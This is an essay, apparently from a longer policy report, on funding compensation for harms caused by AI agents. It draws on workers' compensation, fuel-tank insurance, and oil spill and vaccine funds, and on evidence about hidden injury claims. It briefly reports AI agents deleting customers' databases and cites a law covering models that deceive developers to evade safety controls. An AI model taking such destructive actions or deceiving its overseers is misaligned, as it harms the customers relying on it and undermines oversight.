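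Tompa and co-authors' *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) graded the evidence by the number, quality and consistency of the studies. It found "moderate evidence" that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that fining or citing firms for breaking safety rules does. But it found few studies, and most used crude proxies for experience rating, such as firm size.

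"Moderate" still seems right for the evidence on claims. The later studies from France and California used better data, and the more reliable estimates mostly fall between 8% and 15%. The evidence is weaker for injuries, because most of these studies could not separate prevention from claims management, and the surveys suggest that firms do both. It is weaker still for deaths. The Upjohn Institute's *Safety at Work* (2025) describes a project that may provide better evidence. The project, which the institute funded in April 2025, will use American and French data to compare firms just above and below the size thresholds in experience rating.

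In California, employers whose premiums rose by about a third had about 8% fewer claims. If AI developers responded in the same way to a similar increase, a developer whose agents deleted 30 databases a year would have two or three fewer deletions.

A developer might respond more strongly than that, because one software change can protect every customer, while a construction firm has to pay for scaffolding and training at every site. Employers also have reasons to prevent injuries apart from workers' compensation, since dangerous jobs require higher wages and an injury stops work. A developer has fewer such incentives, so a charge for each deletion could make a larger difference to it. But a developer holds the logs of what its agent did, and contesting a claim may cost it less than fixing the agent.

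## What happens to safety when a fund charges every firm the same?

A fund that charges every developer the same rate is the cheapest to run, because it doesn't have to track who caused which harm. But a developer then pays no more when it causes more harm. In the late 1980s, several American states set up funds like this for leaking fuel tanks. Michigan later closed its fund and sent tank owners to private insurers, which charged more for dangerous tanks. Leaks then fell further in Michigan than in two neighboring states that kept their funds.

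### Fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana

Most underground fuel tanks are at gas stations. Steel tanks corrode, and leaked fuel can reach drinking water. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of insurance or by joining a state fund with similar coverage. Station owners protested that private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states created funds.

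*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all had nearly identical funds by 1989. Owners in such funds typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or had rusted for 30 years. Most of the money came from a tax on motor fuel, usually about a cent a gallon. The funds paid for cleanup and for damage to neighbors.

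By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1, 1995, owners in the state had to buy private insurance.

The private insurers based their premiums on the age and construction of the tanks. In 1997, three of them charged between $825 and $1,350 a year to cover a station with three new fiberglass tanks. For three bare steel tanks from 1975 with no corrosion protection, one insurer charged $3,800, another charged $5,610 and the third refused coverage. A past leak also raised the premium, by 10% to 20% at one large insurer.

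| State | How owners paid after 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private premiums based on risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | Flat fee and fuel tax | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | Flat fee and fuel tax | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that this meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs.

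That estimate assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks as Illinois's. But Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch still prevented about 2,000 leaks, or about 27% of the leaks Michigan would have had with the fund.

### How the owners responded

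About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the number at similar Illinois stations barely changed. Their number of tanks more than 20 years old held steady, while it rose by 31% at the Illinois stations. The rest came mainly from which stations closed. Michigan's stations did not close at a higher rate than those in Illinois, but the ones that closed had leaked more often than the ones that closed in Illinois.

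Private premiums made it worth replacing a tank before it leaked. At one insurer's 2004 rates, a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them. Doing the $100,000 replacement a year earlier cost roughly $2,700. Illinois owners saved nothing on premiums by replacing tanks, and many seem to have waited until federal rules forced them to act. The number of active sites in the state dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the deadline for upgrading old tanks. Michigan had no such drop, because most of its substandard sites had already closed or upgraded.

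The study can't show how much of this was due to pricing by risk, because the switch also changed other things. Michigan's owners lost a large subsidy, since the flat fee had covered only a small part of their insurance's value. Private insurers also encouraged them to hire outside firms for leak detection and maintenance. An expensive flat premium might also have led stations to remove spare tanks, but it would have given them no particular reason to remove the old ones.

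Only Michigan switched, so something else about the state could explain part of the result. Its tanks were older than its neighbors', and the federal deadline may have forced more replacements there. But the gap between Michigan and Illinois narrowed in 1996, the first full year of private insurance and well before the deadline. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their own funds.

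Owners with private insurance also had more reason to hide a leak, because reporting it would raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains much. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day. A leak was also harder to hide than a worker's back pain, because regulators required an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank, and anyone buying the site would normally test the soil.

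### Regulation alongside a flat charge

Trout argues that national compensation funds financed by a fixed levy create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and do nothing to make firms safer. He thinks they are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. His argument rests on theory and common sense, but the fuel tank study partly supports it. Leaks fell by nearly half in Illinois and Indiana despite the flat fee, probably in large part because federal rules required leak detection by 1993 and corrosion protection by 1998. Michigan had the same federal rules, and its leaks fell further once what owners paid also depended on their risk.

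Regulation worked less well when the funds had to enforce it. Owners were supposed to meet the federal technical standards to get coverage, but an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators did not necessarily refuse owners who broke the rules. Owners and legislators had come to see cleanup money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have left the pollution in the ground.

An AI fund would have a similar problem. If it refused to pay the framing shop because the developer had broken a safety rule, it would punish the victim. The fund would have to pay the shop and bill or fine the developer separately.

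*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that small tank owners can escape fines by going bankrupt, and that firms ignore safety mandates. Insurance priced by risk can still work even then, because an owner has to pay the premium before anything goes wrong. Trout's condition therefore requires a regulator that checks and enforces its rules, which costs money and removes some of the appeal of a cheap fund.

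### The oil spill fund can bill the spiller

Trout's example of a fund with severe moral hazard is the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), its levy started at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and had risen to 9 cents by 2017. The IRS announced that the levy expired on December 31, 2025, and that oil companies would pay 18 cents a barrel in 2026 for a separate fund that cleans up hazardous waste. The oil spill fund can manage without the levy for now because it held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024 and its interest has recently exceeded its spending.

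A careless oil company pays more than the flat levy, however. Federal law also makes the company liable for the cleanup and for economic damage, so the fund can recover its payments from the company. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion themselves. The state tank funds fit Trout's description better, because they took over most of the owner's costs.

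An oil company is under less financial pressure to contain a spill once its costs pass a legal limit, which applies in some circumstances. Suppose a company's limit is $100 million and it causes a $300 million spill. If the limit applies, the company can ask the fund to reimburse $200 million. It then has little financial reason to stop a $100 million spill from becoming a $300 million one, apart from fines and damage to its reputation.

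Comparing the number of spills before and after 1990 could not isolate the levy's effect, because Congress rewrote the liability rules that same year. The levy also lapsed from 1995 to 2006 and again in 2019. In theory, pausing a flat levy should not have changed how carefully companies handled oil.

A fund for self-driving car crashes, financed by a tax on car sales, could remove more of the pressure. According to the summary of legal scholar Pearl's plan in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), once a victim accepted the fund's money, car insurers could no longer pursue whoever was responsible, though they could reclaim earlier payments from the victim's award.

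### Vaccines have other safeguards

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits threatened to cause vaccine shortages. HRSA's official guide, *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, gives the current levy as 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The levy on a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore $2.25, whoever makes it.

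According to the GAO, Congress's auditing office, people with certain vaccine injuries must file a claim with the federal compensation program before they can sue. If the injury is on an official list, they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, but the government can defeat the claim by proving that it didn't. People who reject the program's decision can sue, but federal law blocks many claims, including those that blame the vaccine's design.

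The vaccine levy used to depend on risk. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* reports that manufacturers originally paid $4.56 for each dose containing whooping cough vaccine, but 6 cents for a dose against diphtheria and tetanus alone. Congress dropped this formula in 1997 because new vaccines, new combinations and changes to the vaccination schedule had made the risks too hard to estimate. The charge for the diphtheria and tetanus dose rose to $1.50. AI products change much faster than vaccines, so a fund that set a separate rate for each type of product would have to revise its rates constantly.

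Even the old formula gave manufacturers no reason to make a safer vaccine of the same type, because the charge was $4.56 for both the original whooping cough vaccine and a newer version with fewer side effects. American children still switched to the newer version in the 1990s, after regulators licensed it and health officials recommended it.

Vaccines support Trout's view that a flat levy can be reasonable alongside strict regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses a vaccine only after clinical trials, inspects the factories, and can require test results and samples from each batch before the manufacturer sells it. Doctors and manufacturers must also report certain problems that appear later. But every manufacturer of a covered vaccine pays the same levy, so there is no comparison group to show whether charging by safety record would have made vaccines safer.

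The United States has no comparable licensing system for AI models, and even if it created one, batch testing would not suit them well. Batch testing works for vaccines because each batch is supposed to be identical to a product that has already passed its trials. AI developers revise their models often, and the same agent can be harmless in one customer's files and destructive in another's. Congress also had a special reason to protect the vaccine supply, since vaccination protects people who never get the vaccine, while the framing shop's neighbors gain very little from its AI agent.

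### New Zealand added a price for claims

New Zealand's accident scheme, run by the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), started charging some employers according to their records. Employers, workers, the self-employed and vehicle owners all pay levies, which are separate from general taxes, according to the New Zealand Gazette. ACC's *Changes we’re proposing for small businesses and self-employed people* proposes an average work levy of 69 New Zealand cents per $100 of earnings for 2026/27, up from 63 cents in 2024/25.

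ACC introduced experience rating and a no-claims discount in April 2011 to encourage employers to prevent injuries and manage them better, according to Scoop's *ACC introduces experience rating today*. *NZ ACC Levy Rates 2026/27*, an unofficial guide from Calculate.co.nz, lists discounts of up to 50% and surcharges of up to 75% for large employers, but only 10% either way for small ones. At the proposed average rate, an employer with a payroll of $5 million could pay between $17,250 and $60,375 a year. An employer with a payroll of $300,000 could save or lose only about $207, which probably wouldn't buy much safety equipment.

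The scheme has since moved toward ignoring more small claims. In its *Consultation on 2025/26*, MBIE, the ministry that oversees ACC, proposed abolishing the no-claims discount and counting an injury only once its medical costs reach $750, up from $500. Calculate.co.nz reports that the higher threshold took effect in April 2026.

ACC's *Experience Rating* (2026) says employers can lower their levy by preventing injuries or helping injured people recover at work. Neither that guidance nor the 2011 announcement reports a measured effect on injuries, so the studies from Canada, France and California are better evidence of what experience rating does.

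### A levy on AI revenue, computing power or usage

A levy on revenue would be the simplest for an AI fund to collect, since developers already keep accounts. But it could penalize safety. Suppose two developers each complete 100 million tasks a year. One charges 10 cents a task, and the other charges 11 cents because its agent asks for confirmation before deleting anything. A 1% levy would cost the careless developer $100,000 and the careful one $110,000. A developer that gave its model away would pay nothing, however much harm the model caused.

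A levy on the computing power used to train models would encourage developers to train smaller ones. That might be useful if the largest models were the most dangerous, but it would not help the framing shop, whose loss came from a missing confirmation step. If the levy also covered the computing power used to run models, it would raise the cost of some precautions. A developer that needed 10% more computing power because it used a second model to check its agent's work would owe 10% more. The fund could exempt safety checks, but it would have to decide which computations qualified.

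A levy on usage would better reflect how often people are exposed to risk, but a developer would pay as much for an agent that summarized an email as for one that could erase a company's backups. The fund could charge more for tasks in which the agent has permission to delete files, much as insurers charged more for old steel tanks. Developers would then have a reason to give agents fewer permissions. But a developer can't easily count the tasks its model performs on other people's computers, and it could reduce its bill by combining several tasks into one.

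The industry might not bear the cost of any of these levies for long. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed funds can spread losses across the public while companies keep the profits. Something similar happened with the fuel tanks, where a fuel tax paid for leaks that station owners could have prevented. A cheap public fund can also keep private insurers out of the market. Tank owners had no reason to buy private insurance while the state offered similar coverage for $100 a tank.

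Still, a flat levy would let a new AI fund start paying victims before anyone knew how to price each developer's risk. The fund would also give developers no financial reason to hide or dispute claims, since a developer could hand over the log of a deleted database, for example, without raising its own contribution. The fund could therefore collect fairly complete records in its first years and later use them to set each developer's levy according to its risk, although developers would then have more reason to withhold logs.

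## Do claims records show the true number of injuries?

If a fund bases levies on claims, a developer can lower its levy by preventing harm or by keeping it unreported. Workers' compensation has the same weakness. A furniture factory's premium falls as much when a foreman talks an injured carpenter out of filing a claim as when a saw guard prevents the injury. Claims can also overstate harm, because some people claim more, or for longer, when benefits are generous.

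claims = real injuries × share claimed + claims that are not genuine

A premium formula uses only the total on the left. Researchers have to estimate the parts on the right separately to find out whether work became safer.

### Higher benefits mostly make claims longer

In *Incentive Effects of Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Krueger (1990) used a national household survey to test whether workers claim more when benefits are higher. A 10% increase in benefits was associated with a 6.7% increase in the share of workers receiving them. States that made workers wait longer for their first payment had fewer recipients.

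But a worker's benefit depends on their previous wage, and people on different wages do different jobs, so comparing people with high and low benefits partly compares electricians with warehouse staff. In *Revisiting Incentive Effects in Workers' Compensation*, Bronchetti and McInerney (2012) used surveys from 1977 to 2004 and controlled for past earnings much more flexibly. With these controls, the increase in recipients from a 10% rise in benefits shrank to less than 1%. Their estimate is more convincing because they also show that the usual, cruder controls produce a much larger effect.

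Higher benefits seem to keep people off work longer. *Workers' Compensation and Injury Duration* (Meyer, Viscusi and Durbin, 1995) examines two sudden increases in the maximum weekly benefit, from $131 to $217 in Kentucky in July 1980 and from $181 to $307 in Michigan in January 1982. The new maximum applied only to workers injured after the change, and only well-paid workers gained from it, because lower-paid workers had never reached the old maximum. Absences grew longer among the well-paid workers, by about 3% to 4% for a 10% increase in benefits, and stayed the same among the others.

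Texas raised its maximum benefit from $540 to $674 in October 2006, which increased benefits for affected workers by about 16%. Cabral and Dillender (2023), in *The Impact of Benefit Generosity on Workers’ Compensation Claims*, found no change in the number of claims for lost income. But the affected workers drew benefits for 11.1% longer, or about two extra weeks, and their medical costs rose by 9.8%. For every extra dollar insurers paid because of the higher rate itself, they paid another $1.40 because of longer absences and more treatment.

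Those two weeks may include both malingering and recovery time that workers couldn't previously afford. Spending on physical therapy and prescription drugs rose, while surgeries and emergency visits did not measurably change. Either way, the accidents were no worse, yet an experience-rated employer would pay more for them.

An AI fund would have a similar problem with lost income. If it paid the framing shop two-thirds of its lost sales for as long as the disruption lasted, the shop would have less reason to recover quickly, and the developer would pay for the delay. The fund could instead pay for a fixed number of weeks. That would keep the developer's charge closer to the harm its agent caused, but would undercompensate some businesses that recover slowly.

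### Separating more injuries from more claims

Researchers can look for outcomes that a worker can't easily exaggerate, such as deaths, which should rise if generous benefits make workers careless. *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury* (Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti, 2020) compares states before and after nine kinds of reform, including changes in cash benefits, the burden of proof and access to doctors. It uses government counts of deaths and injuries instead of compensation claims. Neither count changed detectably, and the estimates generally rule out changes much larger than single-digit percentages.

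The older study *Claims Reporting and Risk Bearing Moral Hazard in Workers' Compensation* estimates the two effects separately. When benefits rose, workers filed more claims for a given level of risk, but the risk fell. The first effect was larger, so total claims went up even though work apparently became safer. A fund that judged developers on claims alone would interpret that increase as a decline in safety.

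### Injuries that nobody claims for

Underreporting is probably the larger error. One way to measure it is a method biologists use to estimate wildlife populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, did this with injury records from six states for 1998 to 2001. Their two "catches" were workers' compensation claims and the federal government's annual survey of employers. In Wisconsin, the federal survey represented 152,069 injuries serious enough to qualify for lost-wage benefits, and 111,484 of them, or 73%, also appeared in the compensation records. Those records held 176,799 injuries in all. If they caught 73% of every kind of case, the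 true total was:

176,799 × 152,069 / 111,484 ≈ 241,000

About 64,000 injuries were therefore missing from the compensation system, including nearly 24,000 that neither source had recorded. Boden and Ozonoff estimate that workers' compensation captured 93% of these injuries in Washington, 75% in Wisconsin and 65% in Minnesota, after adjusting for industry, type of injury and other differences. Across the six states, the system missed more than 180,000 injuries.

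Those figures understate how many injuries are missed. The method assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an injury more likely to appear in the other, but the same manager may fill in both forms, and an injury that a worker tells nobody about will appear in neither. If the odds of a claim were five times as high for an injury in the federal survey as for one outside it, the capture rate would fall to 52% in Minnesota and the number of missed injuries would exceed 450,000.

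The federal survey missed even more injuries than workers' compensation did, almost 340,000 on the optimistic assumption. Boden and Ozonoff also cite evidence that employers report 10% fewer injuries to that survey after a state makes compensation claims harder to file. This weakens Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti's result for nonfatal injuries, which relies on the same survey, but not their result for deaths.

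Even severe injuries can go uncompensated. *Adding Inequality to Injury*, a report from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, describes a Massachusetts review in which about 20% of recorded work-related amputations led to no workers' compensation benefits. In a similar California study, the figure was a third. The report also cites estimates that fewer than 40% of eligible workers apply for benefits, and that workers' compensation pays only about 21% of the lost wages and medical costs of work injuries and illnesses. Workers, their families and private health insurance pay nearly 63%, and taxpayers pay the rest. On those figures, even an employer that paid for all its own claims would pay only about one-fifth of these costs.

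### Why workers don't claim

Most of the missing claims don't seem to involve an employer's misconduct. Saunders, Cardoso and O'Grady (2020), in *Estimates of the Nature and Extent of Claim Suppression*, surveyed 699 people in British Columbia who said they had been hurt or become ill through work in the previous three years. Among those who lost at least two days of work, 53.7% had not claimed. Asked why, about 40% of this group said they didn't know their rights or how to apply, 36% didn't think claiming was worth the time, and only 14% mentioned pressure, including from colleagues. A similar survey in Manitoba found that 40.2% had not claimed.

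Some of these people may not have qualified for benefits, and the researchers deliberately surveyed extra workers from groups more likely to face pressure. They estimate that between 3.7% and 13.0% of the sample experienced claim suppression, meaning that a firm acted to stop a genuine injury from being reported or claimed. The low figure includes only people who lost at least two days of work and didn't apply because they feared trouble or because their employer pressured them. The high figure includes everyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them over it, even if they claimed anyway. The researchers think the true figure is nearer the low end.

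About a third of the workers who described this pressure also said their employer helped them file. A supervisor may have discouraged the claim while the personnel office sent in the form, or the company may have given in once the worker insisted.

### How employers keep injuries off the record

Some employers pay a whole crew a bonus for an injury-free period, so everyone loses it if one worker reports a sprained wrist. In the British Columbia survey, 40.7% of employers whose workers described suppression had such a scheme, compared with 6.4% of the others. The bonuses may cause the suppression, or managers who dislike claims may be more likely both to offer bonuses and to pressure workers not to report injuries.

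Employers can also make an injury look minor. Reviewers checked 1,043 accepted claims recorded as involving no lost work time and found signs in 4.1% to 12.1% of them that the worker had missed work. In most American states, the rating formula counts only 30% of a claim without lost wages, so recording an injury this way would substantially reduce the claim's effect on the employer's premium. An employer can also keep paying an injured worker's wages on condition that the worker doesn't file a claim.

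Employers can legally contest claims, but doing so can discourage workers from pursuing valid ones. Reviewers for Saunders and colleagues examined 601 claims for lost time that the agency had rejected or suspended, or that workers had abandoned. Between 11.8% and 18.6% of the files contained evidence of a genuine work injury. Between 2.3% and 8.3% showed possible signs of employer pressure, such as an objection to a claim when the doctor had recommended at least a week off.

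Employers can also avoid higher premiums by giving dangerous jobs to temporary workers. When a factory uses a worker from a staffing agency, the agency's insurance generally covers any injury, so the factory's premium doesn't rise. OSHA suspects that some employers assign dangerous tasks to agency workers for this reason, and reports that temporary workers in construction and manufacturing in Washington State had twice the injury rate of regular staff. Some of that gap may come from inexperience and poor training. But even if nobody intends to manipulate a premium, it is bad for safety when the factory controls the hazard and doesn't pay for the injuries.

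It can be very hard to tell a safe employer from one that hides injuries. *How BC Megaprojects Were Cleared of Suppressing Injured Workers' Claims* (MacLeod, 2025) describes investigations of four huge construction projects in British Columbia, including the Site C dam. All four used on-site medical services from the same company, and investigators suspected a "second-tier compensation system" that bypassed the official one. In 2024, Site C's lost-time injury rate was one-twentieth of the provincial average for heavy construction. WorkSafeBC, the provincial agency that runs workers' compensation, cleared all four projects in 2025. Its inspectors opened and closed each final inspection in a single day, with no workers on site, and their reports don't describe the evidence they reviewed. Site C may have been that safe, but outsiders can't check this from the reports.

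A company can suppress an injury claim without seeing it as a cover-up. The Tyee's *BC Hydro Illegally Dissuaded Worker Seeking Injury Pay* (2026) reports a finding against the public utility that owns Site C, in a case about one worker. According to the decision, BC Hydro might have wanted to finish its own investigation first or been worried about the worker, but neither motive ruled out an intention to dissuade. BC Hydro denies intentional suppression and says employers were unsure how to report mental disorders. An AI developer that asked a customer to wait while its engineers investigated could also discourage a claim, even with good intentions.

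### Does experience rating make hiding worse?

Experience rating makes hiding injuries more profitable. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012) gives the example of a small California employer for which one $3,700 claim raised premiums by $12,000 over three years. The employer could save $8,300 by paying the doctor and the lost wages itself.

Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of British Columbia's workers' compensation appeal tribunal, blames experience rating for widespread claim suppression in the province. He has estimated that at least 45,000 injuries there went unreported in 2019. MacLeod (2025), in *WorkSafeBC's Failures 'a Major Embarrassment,' Says Report*, reports that WorkSafeBC disagrees that experience rating encourages suppression and says it encourages employers to prevent injuries. The advocacy site Injured Workers Online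 recounts that a 2012 review by Professor Arthurs called Ontario's experience rating system a "moral crisis". Ontario later gave experience rating more weight in setting premiums.

Experience rating can't explain all the missing injuries. The federal survey of employers has no direct effect on premiums, yet it misses more injuries than workers' compensation does. Many workers also don't know how to claim. It is harder to tell whether experience rating adds to the problem, and by how much.

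The surveys that found experience-rated firms monitoring and appealing more claims suggest that experience rating adds to underreporting. Campolieti and colleagues' findings in British Columbia suggest the same, because the claims that became less frequent under experience rating were those for medical care alone and for short-term disability, and minor injuries are the easiest to hide. Neither finding shows how many injuries employers hid, because an appeal may be justified and minor injuries may also be the easiest to prevent.

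Defenders of experience rating test for hidden claims by looking at the average cost per claim. If employers hid claims, they would mostly hide small ones, which would raise the average. Suppose a group of employers has 80 claims costing $1,000 each and 20 costing $20,000 each, an average of $4,800. If they hide 17 of the small claims, the average rises to about $5,580. Neuhauser and colleagues studied small California employers that had just become experience-rated. Claims fell, but the average cost per claim did not change, so the researchers concluded that the employers had become safer.

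That is good evidence against the idea that employers only hid cheap claims. But an employer might hide small claims and also bring badly injured workers back to light duties sooner, which lowers the cost of large claims. In the example, cutting the cost of each large claim by 16% would return the average to $4,800 without preventing any injuries. Neuhauser and colleagues also presented this work as slides, some of which they marked as preliminary.

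The same uncertainty applies to the 17% fall in California claims that Zhang and colleagues reported, quite apart from its lack of statistical significance. Suppose the newly rated employers had 1,000 injuries a year and workers claimed for 60% of them. A 17% fall takes the number of claims from 600 to 498. The change in injuries depends on what happened to reporting:

| Share of injuries claimed afterward | Injuries behind the 498 claims | Change in injuries |
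|---|---|---|
| 60% | 830 | −17% |
| 55% | 905 | −9.5% |
| 49.8% | 1,000 | None |
| 45% | 1,107 | +11% |

A drop of five percentage points in reporting would account for almost half of the apparent improvement, and a drop of about ten points would account for all of it. Estimated reporting rates differ by nearly 30 points between states, so changes of this size are plausible. Experience rating probably prevents some injuries, given the French evidence from workers' own reports of their conditions, but the fall in claims is best read as an upper limit on its effect.

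### Harm that victims can't see

Someone harmed by AI may not know that they were harmed or that AI caused it, whereas a carpenter who cuts his hand knows that he is hurt and that it happened at work. For example, a job applicant whom a faulty hiring system rejects gets the same email as every other rejected applicant, so they may not learn that the system was at fault.

Suppose such a system unfairly rejects 1,000 people. If 20% of them suspect that software was responsible, half of those hear about the fund, and half of those can identify the product, the fund gets 50 claims. The developer's record then shows 5% of the harm. Experience rating would give the developer very little reason to fix the system, even if it paid every claim in full. Employers that use the system could name it in their rejection letters, which would help applicants identify the product, but most applicants still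 couldn't tell an unfair rejection from a fair one.

The framing shop at least knows that its database is gone. It may not know whether the agent, an employee or a hacker deleted it, and the developer may hold the best record of what the agent did. The shop could also blame the agent for an employee's mistake, either in error or dishonestly. Complete logs would show whether the agent was responsible, so the fund could presume that it was whenever the developer failed to produce them. The developer would then have a reason to keep its logs for longer than a claim usually takes.

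Developers could use methods like the employer's. A support team could offer the shop a $5,000 credit if it didn't file a claim, much as some employers offer wages. A developer could argue that the shop's instructions caused the deletion. It could also sell risky features through a small reseller so that the claims went on the reseller's record, as a factory can by using agency workers. But banning all private settlements would go too far. Railway restored PocketOS's data, and a fund should encourage companies to repair damage quickly. The fund could let developers settle as long as they reported the incident and the amount.

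### What AI developers already have to report

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. The laws focus on severe harm, so they would provide little of the data a fund would need for everyday claims.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers injuries or deaths caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its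 developer to get around safety controls, even if nobody is hurt. A large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones.

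The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them for violations a year later. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The act separately requires reporting for high-risk systems such as hiring software, generally within 15 days, but EU lawmakers have moved to delay the main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

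The PocketOS deletion would probably not have counted in California, because it injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The EU's wording on property is broader, but one small company's lost records might not be serious enough to count.

Little is publicly known about compliance. California's office doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027, and New York's law isn't yet in force. Even when the totals appear, a low number could mean that there were few incidents or that developers reported few of them, as with the low injury rate at Site C. California also lets the public report incidents, so the state may eventually be able to compare the two sources.

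### Making concealment unprofitable

An AI fund could use Boden and Ozonoff's method if it had a second source of injury records that developers didn't control. Cloud hosts might provide one, because customers ask them to restore lost data. Suppose that in one year the fund receives 100 claims against one developer and 80 against another. The hosts' records show that 80% of known deletions by the first developer's agents led to claims, but only 40% of those by the second's. The estimated totals are 125 and 200. If the fund charged by number of claims, the first developer would pay more, though its agents did less damage. If it charged by estimated harm, the second would pay more, and developers would gain much less by discouraging claims.

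The second source has to be reasonably independent. Press reports and public databases such as the OECD's would mostly include dramatic cases, which are also the most likely to lead to claims. Using them would make reporting look more complete than it was.

Audits could find harm that neither customers nor hosts had noticed. The fund's auditors could draw a random sample of an agent's sessions and look for destroyed files. If they found 6 cases in 20,000 sessions, a developer with 2 million sessions a year would have had about 600, give or take a few hundred. They would learn almost nothing about rarer harms from a sample that small, so they would also need software to search the full logs, with protections for customers' privacy. They should publish what they examined, as Petrie recommends for WorkSafeBC's investigations.

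An AI fund could keep an auditor assigned to each leading developer, a big advantage over workers' compensation systems. WorkSafeBC, for example, has six officers dedicated to claim suppression and about 281,000 employers to watch. But an AI fund would have few similar firms to compare. WorkSafeBC has developed a tool to help identify possible suppression, and some other workers' compensation systems already flag unusually low injury rates. Flagging low rates works better with hundreds of building contractors than with five AI companies selling different products.

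Detecting claim suppression does little good without penalties. MacLeod reports that WorkSafeBC investigated possible suppression 927 times from 2018 to 2021 and that only four investigations resulted in penalties. In 2024 it ruled on 20,264 claims for which the employer had never filed the required report, and it investigated none of those failures. A dedicated enforcement team created that year carried out 60 suppression investigations in its first year, four of which led to penalties totaling about $27,000. If a tenth of Petrie's 45,000 unreported injuries involved illegal pressure, an employer's expected penalty was about $6 per suppressed claim. Ripplinger (2025) explains in *Ask an officer* that amendments to the province's compensation law make suppression a violation subject to penalty, and that WorkSafeBC has revised how it investigates complaints.

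A penalty deters concealment only if it exceeds the amount the developer saves divided by its chance of being caught. If hiding the framing shop's claim saves $30,000 and the fund detects one hidden claim in 20, the penalty has to be more than $600,000. Raising the detection rate to one in two would cut that to $60,000. The smaller penalty is fairer to a developer that missed a report by accident, and a small developer is more likely to be able to pay it.

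A fund would also benefit from reports of near misses, such as when a confirmation step stops an agent from deleting a database. Near misses are much more common than losses and could reveal a dangerous model before many customers were hurt. Developers won't volunteer them if each report raises the levy. American aviation has addressed this reluctance to report since the 1970s by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty for it.

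An AI fund could similarly leave near misses out of the levy calculation, but a discount for each report would invite thousands of trivial reports. Rewarding complete reporting would work better. Suppose auditors found 50 serious near misses in a developer's logs. The developer would earn a discount if it had already reported 45 of them, but not if it had reported only 10. Actual losses would still count in full, so a developer couldn't avoid paying for the framing shop's database by reporting the incident.

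## Do insurers' inspections prevent accidents?

An auditor who searches a developer's logs for unreported losses could also look for dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. Through their loss control programs, workers' compensation insurers have inspected workplaces for such dangers for more than a century. *The Impact of a State-Based Workers’ Compensation Insurer’s Risk Control Services*, by Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, reports that Travelers alone employed 220 inspectors in 1915, who made 235,000 inspections that year.

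A randomized study in California found that government inspections prevent injuries. The evidence that insurers' visits do the same is weaker, because most of it comes from employers that asked for a visit.

### What happens on a visit

Suppose a furniture factory applies for a policy. The insurer sends a consultant to walk through the building and ask about the saws, the lifting, the safety training and how the factory brings injured workers back to work. The consultant reports to an underwriter, who decides whether to insure the factory and at what price. *Workers' Compensation Insurer Risk Control Systems*, by Moore, Wurzelbacher and Shockey, describes interviews with nine private and state insurers, eight of which surveyed applicants this way.

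If the insurer accepted the factory, the consultant sent written recommendations, such as fitting a guard to a saw. The largest insurer's library held more than 550 standard recommendations. Consultants encouraged employers to follow the advice by showing how much money a change would save, or by warning that the premium might rise. Some told new customers that they could lose their policy if they ignored it. One insurer returned part of the premium to high-risk employers that met the terms of its safety program.

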